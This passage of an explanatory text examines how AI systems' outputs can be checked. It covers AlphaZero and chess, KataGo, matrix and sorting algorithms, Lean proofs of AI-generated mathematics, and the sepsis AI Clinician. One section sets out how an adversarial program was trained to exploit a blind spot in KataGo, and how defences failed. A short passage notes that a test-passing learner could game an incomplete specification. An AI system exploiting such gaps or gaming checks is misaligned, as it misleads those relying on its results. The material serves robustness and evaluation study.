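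This amounts to only 11 more correct answers. Of the 13 concepts tested, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for this mixture of gains and losses. With an error of 0.3, the gain would still be nearly three standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

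A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The grandmasters might have improved simply because they had learned that the puzzles called for strange moves. Schut and her colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players at this level are less open to it because they always look for unusual ideas, which is reasonable, but they didn't test it. When they taught the weaker network, they also trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, and it improved much less. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions in the same way, though finding more players of this strength would have been difficult.

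An answer in this study also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. This standard is sensible because AlphaZero is stronger than any human, but it counts an equally good alternative as a mistake. The four training runs' different replies to the Ruy Lopez show that such alternatives can exist. After studying, some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so the scores may also understate what they had learned.

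One of the concepts shows what the grandmasters were learning. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The detour matters in one line from the search, where White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, and the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. White is better in that position but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

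For that one position, the search gave a reason a player can use, because its line ended in something a grandmaster could recognise. The concept behind it is less clear. In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared an unusual pawn advance in front of its own king. The researchers roughly describe the concept in terms of piece placement, the opponent's weaknesses and prevention, but concede that it is not clear exactly what the examples have in common. If the grandmasters learned the concept, they learned it from examples, much as a network would, without anyone explaining it, and could not necessarily state it afterwards.

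### What the network does before any search

Jenner and colleagues showed in 2024 that the network in Leela Chess Zero does some looking ahead itself, as well as supplying the judgement for a separate search program. They had three kinds of evidence, all from difficult positions with one clearly best line of play.

Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. The researchers found that the network's choice of move got unusually worse when they replaced the activations on the square where the player's move after this one would land. They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves back to the squares of earlier ones. A simple probe could predict the player's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

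The first result matters most because it comes from an intervention. It means that some of the calculation takes place inside the network at each position, so a printout of Leela's search would leave that part out. Jenner and colleagues did not trace how the network finds those later moves.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues concluded that better play takes a network further from human ideas. They studied a chess network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search, and they describe its later layers as "alien". Simple probes could recognise human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% by the fifteenth of 18 layers.

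This network did not learn by reinforcement learning. Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind had trained it on positions from 10 million human games, using Stockfish's score for each move as the label. Learning from reward therefore cannot explain the drop in accuracy, although AlphaZero's later layers show something similar for a few concepts. The drop may occur because the network has to recognise a well-placed knight early on, but once it has used that fact to compare moves, it no longer needs to keep it in a form that a simple probe can read. The team did not intervene on the activations, so it could not tell whether the network chose its moves without these concepts or had already used them in earlier layers.

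Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in random places, so memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did 1 to 12 percentage points worse on 240 Chess960 positions that they collected and experts labelled, depending on the concept and the kind of probe. The network also plays much worse at Chess960. Both results suggest that it relies partly on familiar arrangements of pieces, and that its strength in ordinary chess is a poor guide to how it will play from an unfamiliar start. In Go, a similar weakness turned up under the ordinary rules.

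### The ring of stones

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. They kept KataGo's weights fixed and rewarded the attacker for winning. When the attacker searched, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for moves that would work against KataGo in particular. It trained first against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

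The first attacker won on a technicality by luring KataGo into passing, which ends the game, when the scoring rules used for computer Go still gave the attacker more points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from doing this and trained the attacker again. The retrained attacker found a way to win that didn't depend on a technicality. It won nearly every game against KataGo without search, and more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

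The attacker is so bad at Go that amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats every human. No single ranking of strength therefore describes all three. The attacker wins only because it leads KataGo into one particular kind of mistake.

To follow the mistake, a reader needs one more rule. Stones of the same colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. An empty point next to a group is a *liberty*, and when the opponent fills the group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. In this corner of a larger board, K marks KataGo's stones and A the attacker's:

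| | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | A | A | A | |
| 5 | A | K | K | K | A |
| 4 | A | K | | K | A |
| 3 | A | K | K | K | A |
| 2 | | A | A | | |

KataGo's eight stones form a ring with two liberties, one inside at d4 and one outside at e2. Suppose the attacker's stones are safe. If it is KataGo's turn, it can extend to e2, which gives the ring new liberties at e1 and f2. If KataGo plays elsewhere, the attacker takes e2, and the ring has only d4 left. KataGo cannot save the ring by playing d4, because that would fill its own last liberty. The attacker then plays d4 and captures all eight stones.

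A beginner who has learned the rule can see this danger. In the real games the ring is much larger, with some of the attacker's stones inside it, and the attacker closes in from outside over many moves. KataGo plays as though the ring were safe. Its estimated chance of winning usually stays high until shortly before the capture, when it is too late to respond, and losing so many stones decides the game.

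One conjecture about the network's weights is that they pass information along a group in a way that leads to miscounting. KataGo's network, like the Sokoban network, mostly combines each point with its neighbours, layer by layer, so information about a liberty has to pass from stone to stone along a long group. In a line of stones the information stops at the end, but in a ring it can travel back to where it started, and the network may then count the same liberty again. This would explain why the shape of the group matters.

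More search made the attack harder without removing the weakness, because KataGo scores most of the thousands of continuations it examines with the same network. If the capture is 30 moves away and the search looks 15 moves ahead, every position at the end of the search still contains a ring that the network rates as safe.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method by studying the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help, the Financial Times reported in February 2023. The weakness was simple enough for a person to understand, remember and exploit, even though nobody can fully explain KataGo's good moves. The attacker also won some games against other strong Go programs that it had never trained against, which suggests that the weakness did not come from an accident in one training run.

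### Attempts at repair

Once the weakness was public, the obvious remedy was to train on it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), tested three defences. In each case they trained a new attacker against the repaired program and measured how often it won:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Self-play from positions with threatened rings | 91% |
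| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

KataGo's developers had already adopted the first defence. They added positions containing threatened rings to the self-play training so that the program would learn from losing such positions. It learned to handle the original attack, but the new attacker found variations that the added positions did not cover.

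For the second defence, the researchers trained an attacker, then trained KataGo against it, and repeated this nine times. The final version resisted the attackers it had trained against, but another attacker still beat it in about four games out of five.

The third defence also tested the conjecture about miscounted liberties. The researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant points of the board can exchange information directly instead of passing it from neighbour to neighbour. The program had the same weakness, which it should have avoided if neighbour-to-neighbour counting were the only cause. The conjecture could still be right for KataGo, but the design of the network cannot be the whole cause. Self-play, which all these programs use, probably contributes. If a program never tries to surround a large ring, its copies get no practice defending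 one, and the situation stays rare in the training data however many games it plays.

Most of the successful new attacks were again versions of the ring. The repaired programs had apparently learned to recognise particular examples of the threat rather than the general rule, which is to count the liberties the ring actually has. The crate game also left it unclear whether a program had stored answers or learned a rule, but here the test cases came from an opponent rewarded for finding the gaps.

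Other weaknesses may exist. Schut and her colleagues cite work from 2022 suggesting that small changes to a position can mislead programs like AlphaZero.

### What a winning record covers

Before the attack, KataGo had about as good a track record as a program can have, built over enormous numbers of games against copies of itself, other programs and strong humans. If it had won 1,000 games in a row against professionals, an observer could have been 95% confident that it would lose fewer than about 3 in 1,000 games of the same kind. That conclusion would have been right, but it would not have covered games against the attacker, of which KataGo lost more than 97%.

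The two figures are compatible because the first describes opponents who play normal Go. Good players avoid strategies that fail against other good players, so their games never tested whether KataGo could defend a large ring. A thousand more of those games would have made the estimate more precise without making the ring any more likely to appear. The CoinRun agents' scores also failed to reveal a weakness, but a researcher could expose it by moving the coin. In Go, nobody knew which part of the position to change until a program searched for it.

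How much this matters depends on whether an opponent in the new situation is looking for the program's mistakes. A player who uses KataGo to study her openings can keep relying on its record, since her positions resemble the ones it has handled well and no one is steering them towards a ring. Someone who staked money on KataGo against an opponent free to practise against it would need different evidence, and the closest available is the result of a serious attempt to make the program fail. Tseng's results show how quickly that evidence can go out of date. Each repaired version did well against the attacks its developers knew about but lost most of its games to the next attack.

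## Algorithms and proofs that can be checked without knowing how they were found

KataGo's developers could not test every possible game of Go, so they relied on its record, which did not cover the ring of stones. For some problems, a person can confirm that an answer is right in every possible case at once. Where the answer came from then hardly matters, as with a finished sudoku. The simplest example is a method for multiplying small tables of numbers. A mathematician found it decades before anyone trained a network to look for similar methods.

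### Seven products instead of eight

A *matrix* is a rectangular table of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, including inside neural networks. Suppose the first matrix has the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has the rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ae + bg | af + bh |
| Bottom | ce + dg | cf + dh |

This takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a way to do it with seven:

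- p1 = (a + d)(e + h)
- p2 = (c + d)e
- p3 = a(f − h)
- p4 = d(g − e)
- p5 = (a + b)h
- p6 = (c − a)(e + f)
- p7 = (b − d)(g + h)

The top left entry is p1 + p4 − p5 + p7, the top right is p3 + p5, the bottom left is p2 + p4, and the bottom right is p1 − p2 + p3 + p6.

Nothing about this list looks right at first sight, but anyone who knows school algebra can check it. For the top left entry, multiply out the brackets:

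- p1 = ae + ah + de + dh
- p4 = dg − de
- −p5 = −ah − bh
- p7 = bg + bh − dg − dh

Everything cancels except ae + bg, which is the correct entry. The other three entries work out the same way. A reader could also check the formula with numbers. If the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the formula gives 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, and the ordinary method gives 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. This tests only one case, while the algebra covers all numbers. Neither check requires knowing how Strassen found his formulas.

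The saving grows with the size of the matrices because the letters can also stand for blocks of numbers. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so Strassen's method needs 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Matrices with 1,024 rows and columns can be split this way ten times, which reduces the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. The method needs extra additions, so it saves time only on fairly large matrices.

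### Matrix multiplication as a game

Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that six multiplications are not enough to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices. Nobody knows the smallest number needed for 4 × 4 matrices, and there are far too many possible methods to try each one. In 2022, DeepMind described in *Nature* a program called AlphaTensor, which searched for better methods by playing a single-player game.

The board records what is missing from each entry of the result. In the 2 × 2 case, the top right entry starts out missing af + bh. In each move, the player chooses one multiplication and which entries to add it to or subtract it from. If the player first adds Strassen's p3, which is af − ah, to the top right, that entry is then missing ah + bh, because the move supplied af but also an unwanted −ah. Adding p5, which is ah + bh, completes the entry. The game ends when no entry is missing anything.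 The player loses one point per move, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores best.

AlphaTensor learned this game by combining a neural network with search, as AlphaZero does. The researchers also trained it on boards they had made by adding up random moves, so they already knew a solution to each one. A finished game is a correct method, however strange the moves look, so the method needs no separate check.

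For 4 × 4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's 49. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. A leftover term such as 2ah counts as zero in this arithmetic, so a method can pass a check modulo 2 and still be wrong for ordinary numbers. The researchers searched for methods in the two kinds of arithmetic separately. With ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor did not beat 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, but it did improve on the best known method for some other sizes.

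| Problem | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | no improvement by mid-2025 |
| 5 × 5, modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 in 2022, 93 in 2025 |
| 4 × 4, complex numbers | 49 | 49 | 48 in 2025 |

Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reached 95 multiplications within days by transforming AlphaTensor's 5 × 5 method until they could drop one. They did not need to know how the network had found it. The 48-multiplication method came from AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Other mathematicians then rewrote that method to work without complex numbers.

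### Sorting three numbers

In 2023, DeepMind used the same approach for a much more ordinary task, sorting a few numbers. Its program AlphaDev wrote sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. The reward depended on how many test inputs the routine sorted correctly and on how fast or short it was. AlphaDev's routine for three numbers had 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the human version, and its routine for five had 42 instead of 46. Its routine for four was the same length as the human version.

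Passing tests is usually weaker evidence than a proof, but tests can prove that a sorting routine is correct for inputs of a fixed length if it only compares and copies numbers. Such a routine behaves the same way for (1, 2, 3) as for (10, 50, 900), because only the order of the numbers matters. Three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties, and five have 541. If the routine correctly sorts one example of each order, it will sort any input of that length.

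The developers of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, accepted routines based on AlphaDev's into their standard C++ library, and programs around the world now run them. DeepMind reported that the routines made sorting up to 70% faster for short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. Cassio Neri soon published a shorter and faster routine for sorting three numbers. The check on AlphaDev's version could not have ruled this out, because it only tests whether the routine sorts correctly.

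People could also explain part of the improvement afterwards. At one point the human routine computed the smallest of A, B and C, although an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C. AlphaDev's routine computed only the smaller of A and B, which gives the same answer. This explains why the shorter code works, but not how the network found it.

Writing a complete specification is harder than it looks, even for sorting. A test that only checks whether the output is in ascending order would accept a routine that always returns 0, 0, 0. The test must also check that the output contains the original numbers. A person would take that requirement for granted, but a learner rewarded for passing the test has no incentive to meet it unless the test includes it.

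### A proof checker that also supplies the reward

Most mathematics can't be checked with a few lines of algebra or 13 test cases. Mathematicians can write longer arguments in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. For example, a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n might begin by treating even and odd n separately. Lean then replaces the original goal with one goal for each case. A valid step proves a goal or turns it into simpler ones, and Lean rejects an invalid step. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

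Proving statements in Lean is enough like a game for AlphaZero's method to work. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which its researchers described in *Nature* in November 2025, uses a language model to propose steps and searches through their consequences. During training, it tried to prove or disprove tens of millions of statements, which another model had translated into Lean from about a million problems in ordinary language. It lost a point for each step and could succeed only with a proof that Lean accepted, so a persuasive but faulty argument earned nothing. Lean supplied the reward during training and also checks the finished proofs.

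Mistranslated problems did little harm in training, because a proof of the wrong statement is still good practice. But they matter a great deal when someone wants the answer to a particular question, so people translated the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems. That was enough for a silver medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained for two or three days on variations of the problem, so its weights were still changing while it worked.

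A year later, an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score with solutions written in ordinary language and graded by former medallists, The Decoder reports. This avoids translation, but a person has to read every line. Translating research mathematics can also take enormous work. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, an OpenAI model's 18-page proof settling a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. To trust the conclusion, a person has to read the statement those lines prove, but not the lines themselves.

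### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, 63% of the 372 groups are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems the model tried.

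Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 results, or about 156. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127, or 34%. The two counts may come from different days, since OpenAI had promised to keep adding Lean proofs, or they may use different definitions of a solved problem. On either count, more than half of the results had no formal check. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI warns that some of these could contain errors and promises to correct them while keeping the earlier versions public.

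OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, with changes that ranged from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These 17 are 2.4% of the total, a poor estimate of the error rate because hardly anyone had read the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check.

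Outside confirmation has been slow. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group says its involvement is not a validation. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quoted Andrew Sutherland of MIT as expecting most of the proofs to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The quality of the writing also varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

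Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Those failures don't matter for a result with a faithful Lean proof, but readers have to rely partly on the model's track record for the other results, and they can't judge that record from a selection of its successes.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company trained the model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it has not disclosed the model's name. OpenAI's researchers credited reinforcement learning for the 2025 Olympiad result, so we can infer that it probably played a part here too. The company has said that most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, computing power equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only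 ten of the proofs. Mathematicians can check a proof without any of this information, which makes mathematics unusual. Doctors, for example, have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for treatment recommendations.

### A correct proof of what?

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the file. That statement may differ from what its author meant, sometimes because of a small convention. In Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0 and have no negatives, 2 − 3 is 0. Lean will accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, although a reader would expect −1. A more serious error is to include an assumption that nothing can satisfy, because any conclusion follows from it. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

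The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced its most famous result, that a smooth flow can blow up. According to figures in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), some ten thousand agents, or copies of a model working together, produced a proof in 88 hours, and a second model translated it into Lean in 17 more.

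The proof uses an external force, chosen very precisely to make the fluid blow up. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that Clay's official wording allows such a force, but that most experts wanted to know what a fluid does without one. About ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the Clay problem settled and the main problem still open. The Lean check could not have revealed the mismatch between the official problem and the experts' question, because it was already in the problem statement that people wrote 26 years earlier. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a blow-up without any force, but they had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends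 on.

OpenAI's Lean proof also did not match the paper it was supposed to verify. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate how this can happen using the expression x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof of this based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but the argument the user wanted to check was still wrong.

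Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in OpenAI's written paper needs control of four more derivatives (repeated rates of change) than it delivers, while the closest Lean version needs five. The Lean version assumes more, so it does not establish the paper's estimate. Another estimate had a different bound and a different proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. So Clay's version of the theorem is probably proved, but a mathematician who uses a step from the paper cannot assume that Lean has checked it.

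Mathematicians also need access to a proof to check it. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another Clay problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists but has not published it, so other mathematicians cannot yet check it.

### Whether a proof without insight is enough

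On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He chose the general approach, and Claude, Anthropic's model, supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he does not yet fully understand the proof. James Maynard of the University of Oxford put the chance that it is correct at 98 or 99%, although at that time nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the statement proved in Lean matches the Riemann Hypothesis.

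A correct proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be useful immediately, even if nobody understood it, because it would establish the many theorems that mathematicians have proved by assuming the hypothesis is true. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. A number theorist, named as Dongryul Kim in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), says OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, has spared him several technical complications in his own work. He is not sure anyone understands the proof, which was still awaiting review.

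But Maynard had hardly doubted the hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," he said. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London argues that mathematics has always been about building structures that help people understand the world, as well as proving results.

Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago agrees that understanding is the goal but still defends Alpöge. He thinks a proof gives people something to study, and "the work on RH can begin". The earlier cases partly support him. People found the reason for AlphaDev's missing instruction, Kauers and Moosbauer improved on AlphaTensor's method, and grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero's moves. But these were all small objects that a few experts could study at leisure. Alpöge says his code is full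 of garbage, and he expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

The critics have a stronger case about the October release, which contained far more proofs than there were people able to read them. In *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit argues that mathematicians earn credit for solving open problems, although a solved problem is only a proxy for new understanding. A company can earn a lot of this credit without adding to understanding. In September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had warned that using open problems to test new models could close off lines of inquiry before they yielded new techniques. Mathematicians can still look for better proofs of results that a machine has already settled, but they may find it harder to get a job or a grant for doing so.

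## Treatment advice for sepsis, which cannot be checked directly

If a patient recovers after receiving less fluid than usual, nobody can rerun her illness to see what the usual amount would have done, so there is no independent check on the dose. Checking is especially hard in sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Treatment clearly affects outcomes on average, but its effect on any one patient is "largely unknowable", according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI advice.

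Sepsis can lower blood pressure until the organs no longer get enough oxygen. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional method of aiming for an average pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluids until they stop helping, and then starting vasopressors. But too much fluid can do harm, and doctors still disagree about the right balance. More than 40% of patients in septic shock, the stage at which fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure, die in hospital.

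### How the AI Clinician learned

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to look for a better balance. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* describes their program, the AI Clinician, which learned from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. Unlike the robot in the corridor, which learned from its own attempts, the AI Clinician never treated anyone. It learned entirely from doctors' past decisions and their patients' outcomes.

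The researchers divided up to three days of each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A standard program then sorted similar blocks into 750 groups. Each group is called a *state*, and a patient might move from state 212 to state 96 during a morning.

In each state, the program chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 combinations. Level 1 means none, and each of the others covers a quarter of the doses that doctors had actually given:

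| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Vasopressor (µg per kg of body weight per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

Next, the researchers counted what happened after each choice. Suppose doctors chose a certain combination 200 times in state 212, and 120 of those times the patient was in state 96 four hours later. The program then sets the chance of that move to 0.6. The researchers left out moves that occurred fewer than five times, so that the program would not recommend treatments doctors had hardly tried.

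The reward was 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if she had died, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per block. To find the best policy, the program started with random choices and calculated the value of every state under them. It then chose the combination with the best expected result for each state, and repeated these two steps until the choices stopped changing.

The finished policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. The researchers tested it on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, with survival to discharge as the outcome because those records did not cover 90 days. Doctors there had given vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time. The researchers estimated the value of the policy at 84.5 and that of the doctors' treatment at 56.9. They found that mortality was lowest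 among patients whose doses happened to match the policy's recommendations.

These values are easier to judge as death rates. Without a discount, a policy under which a fraction m of patients die has a value of 100 − 200m. The Boston records averaged about 14 blocks, and discounting over that length multiplies the value by about 0.87. The doctors' 56.9 then corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% who died in the test hospitals, and the AI's 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%. The conversion is rough, but even with no discount the AI's rate would be about 8%, half the real one. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed, so an improvement of this size is hard to believe. They wrote only that even a small reduction in mortality would save tens of thousands of lives a year, and did not predict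 one this large.

### A table and a network

The AI Clinician's policy is a table of patient states, not a neural network. Anyone who has the table can look up a patient's state, the recommended doses, and how often doctors gave those doses in that state. The reason for a recommendation is also clear, because the program picks the doses with the best estimated outcomes for patients in that state.

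Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) had already applied a deep network to the same problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Their network received the patient's measurements as a list of numbers instead of one of 750 labels, so it could treat two patients differently even if the table would have put them in the same state. The researchers also used shaped rewards, which add smaller signals before the final one. An earlier paper on this approach, *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), claimed that such a policy could reduce hospital mortality by 1.8–3.6%, from a baseline of 13.7%.

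Doctors can look up the reason for the table's advice, but not for the network's. Yet both policies came from past records, and neither team had tried its policy on patients. A doctor could read all 750 rows of the AI Clinician's table and still not know whether following them would save lives, so making a policy readable does not remove the need to test it.

The table is also less readable than it looks, because its states are clusters of similar measurements, not diagnoses, and the doses it recommends can depend on the random starting point of the clustering. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, sorted sepsis patients into 100 clusters and learned a policy from them. They then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies recommended the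 same treatment as the original in 26% of cases. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

The AI Clinician's developers built 500 models from different groupings of the patient data and kept the one with the best conservative estimate of performance. Choosing the best of 500 favours models that happened to do well on the records used to choose them, so the later test on other hospitals was an important safeguard. That test could not correct faults in the estimation method, because the selection had used much the same method.

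### Why old records are weak evidence

Researchers want to know how patients would have fared under the new policy, but the records contain only the results of what doctors did. A common solution is *importance sampling*, which gives each past patient a weight. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be a patient's states, and a₁, a₂ and so on the treatments her doctors gave. Over T steps, her weight is:

w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_doctors(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | s_T) / π_doctors(a_T | s_T)]

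Each factor is the new policy's probability for the treatment she received, divided by the doctors' probability for it. The weight is large if she received a treatment that the new policy would often choose but doctors seldom do. Multiplying each patient's outcome by her weight and averaging the results gives an estimate of the new policy's value.

If the new policy always recommends the same treatment in a given state, it assigns a probability of 1 to the doctors' choice when they matched it and 0 when they did not, and a single 0 makes the product 0. If doctors match the policy 30% of the time at each of 10 independent steps, the share of patients who match throughout is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Each of these patients has a weight of about 169,000, and everyone else has a weight of 0. The expected number of such patients among 79,073 admissions is less than 0.5.

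Real decisions are not independent, because a patient who gets no vasopressor in one block usually gets none in the next. Full matches are therefore more common than this, but still rare. Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test data, on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those 25 stayed for 3.7 blocks on average, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

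A widely used variant divides the result by the sum of the weights. This keeps the estimate within the possible range of −100 to 100, whereas the plain version missed that range by many orders of magnitude in Gottesman's tests. But the variant still relies on the same patients, so if only one matched and she survived, the estimate would be close to 100.

The AI Clinician's developers used this variant and also softened their policy for the evaluation, so that it chose its preferred treatment 99% of the time and another treatment 1% of the time. This gave every patient a weight above zero. Suppose doctors choose the preferred treatment 30% of the time, and at one step they instead give a treatment they choose 10% of the time. If the 1% is spread evenly over the 24 alternatives, that mismatch makes the patient's weight about 800 times smaller than a match would. In the example with 10 steps,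 about 11 of the 79,073 patients would match at nine steps, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on them.

Patients whose treatment matches the policy may also differ from the rest. A policy of never giving either treatment matches only patients who received neither, and doctors leave patients untreated mostly because they are less ill. In one of Gottesman's comparisons, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy.

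More records would not fix this last problem. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, but half of them look worse at the bedside in ways the records omit. Doctors give a high dose of the drug to 400 of the worse half and 100 of the others. The high dose cuts deaths from 40% to 30% among the worse patients and from 10% to 5% among the others, so it helps both groups. But 125 of the 500 patients on the high dose die, or 25%, against 80 of the other 500, or 16%. A program trained on these records would wrongly estimate that the high dose increases deaths. Statisticians call the missing information a *confounder*, and calculations on the records alone cannot rule one out.

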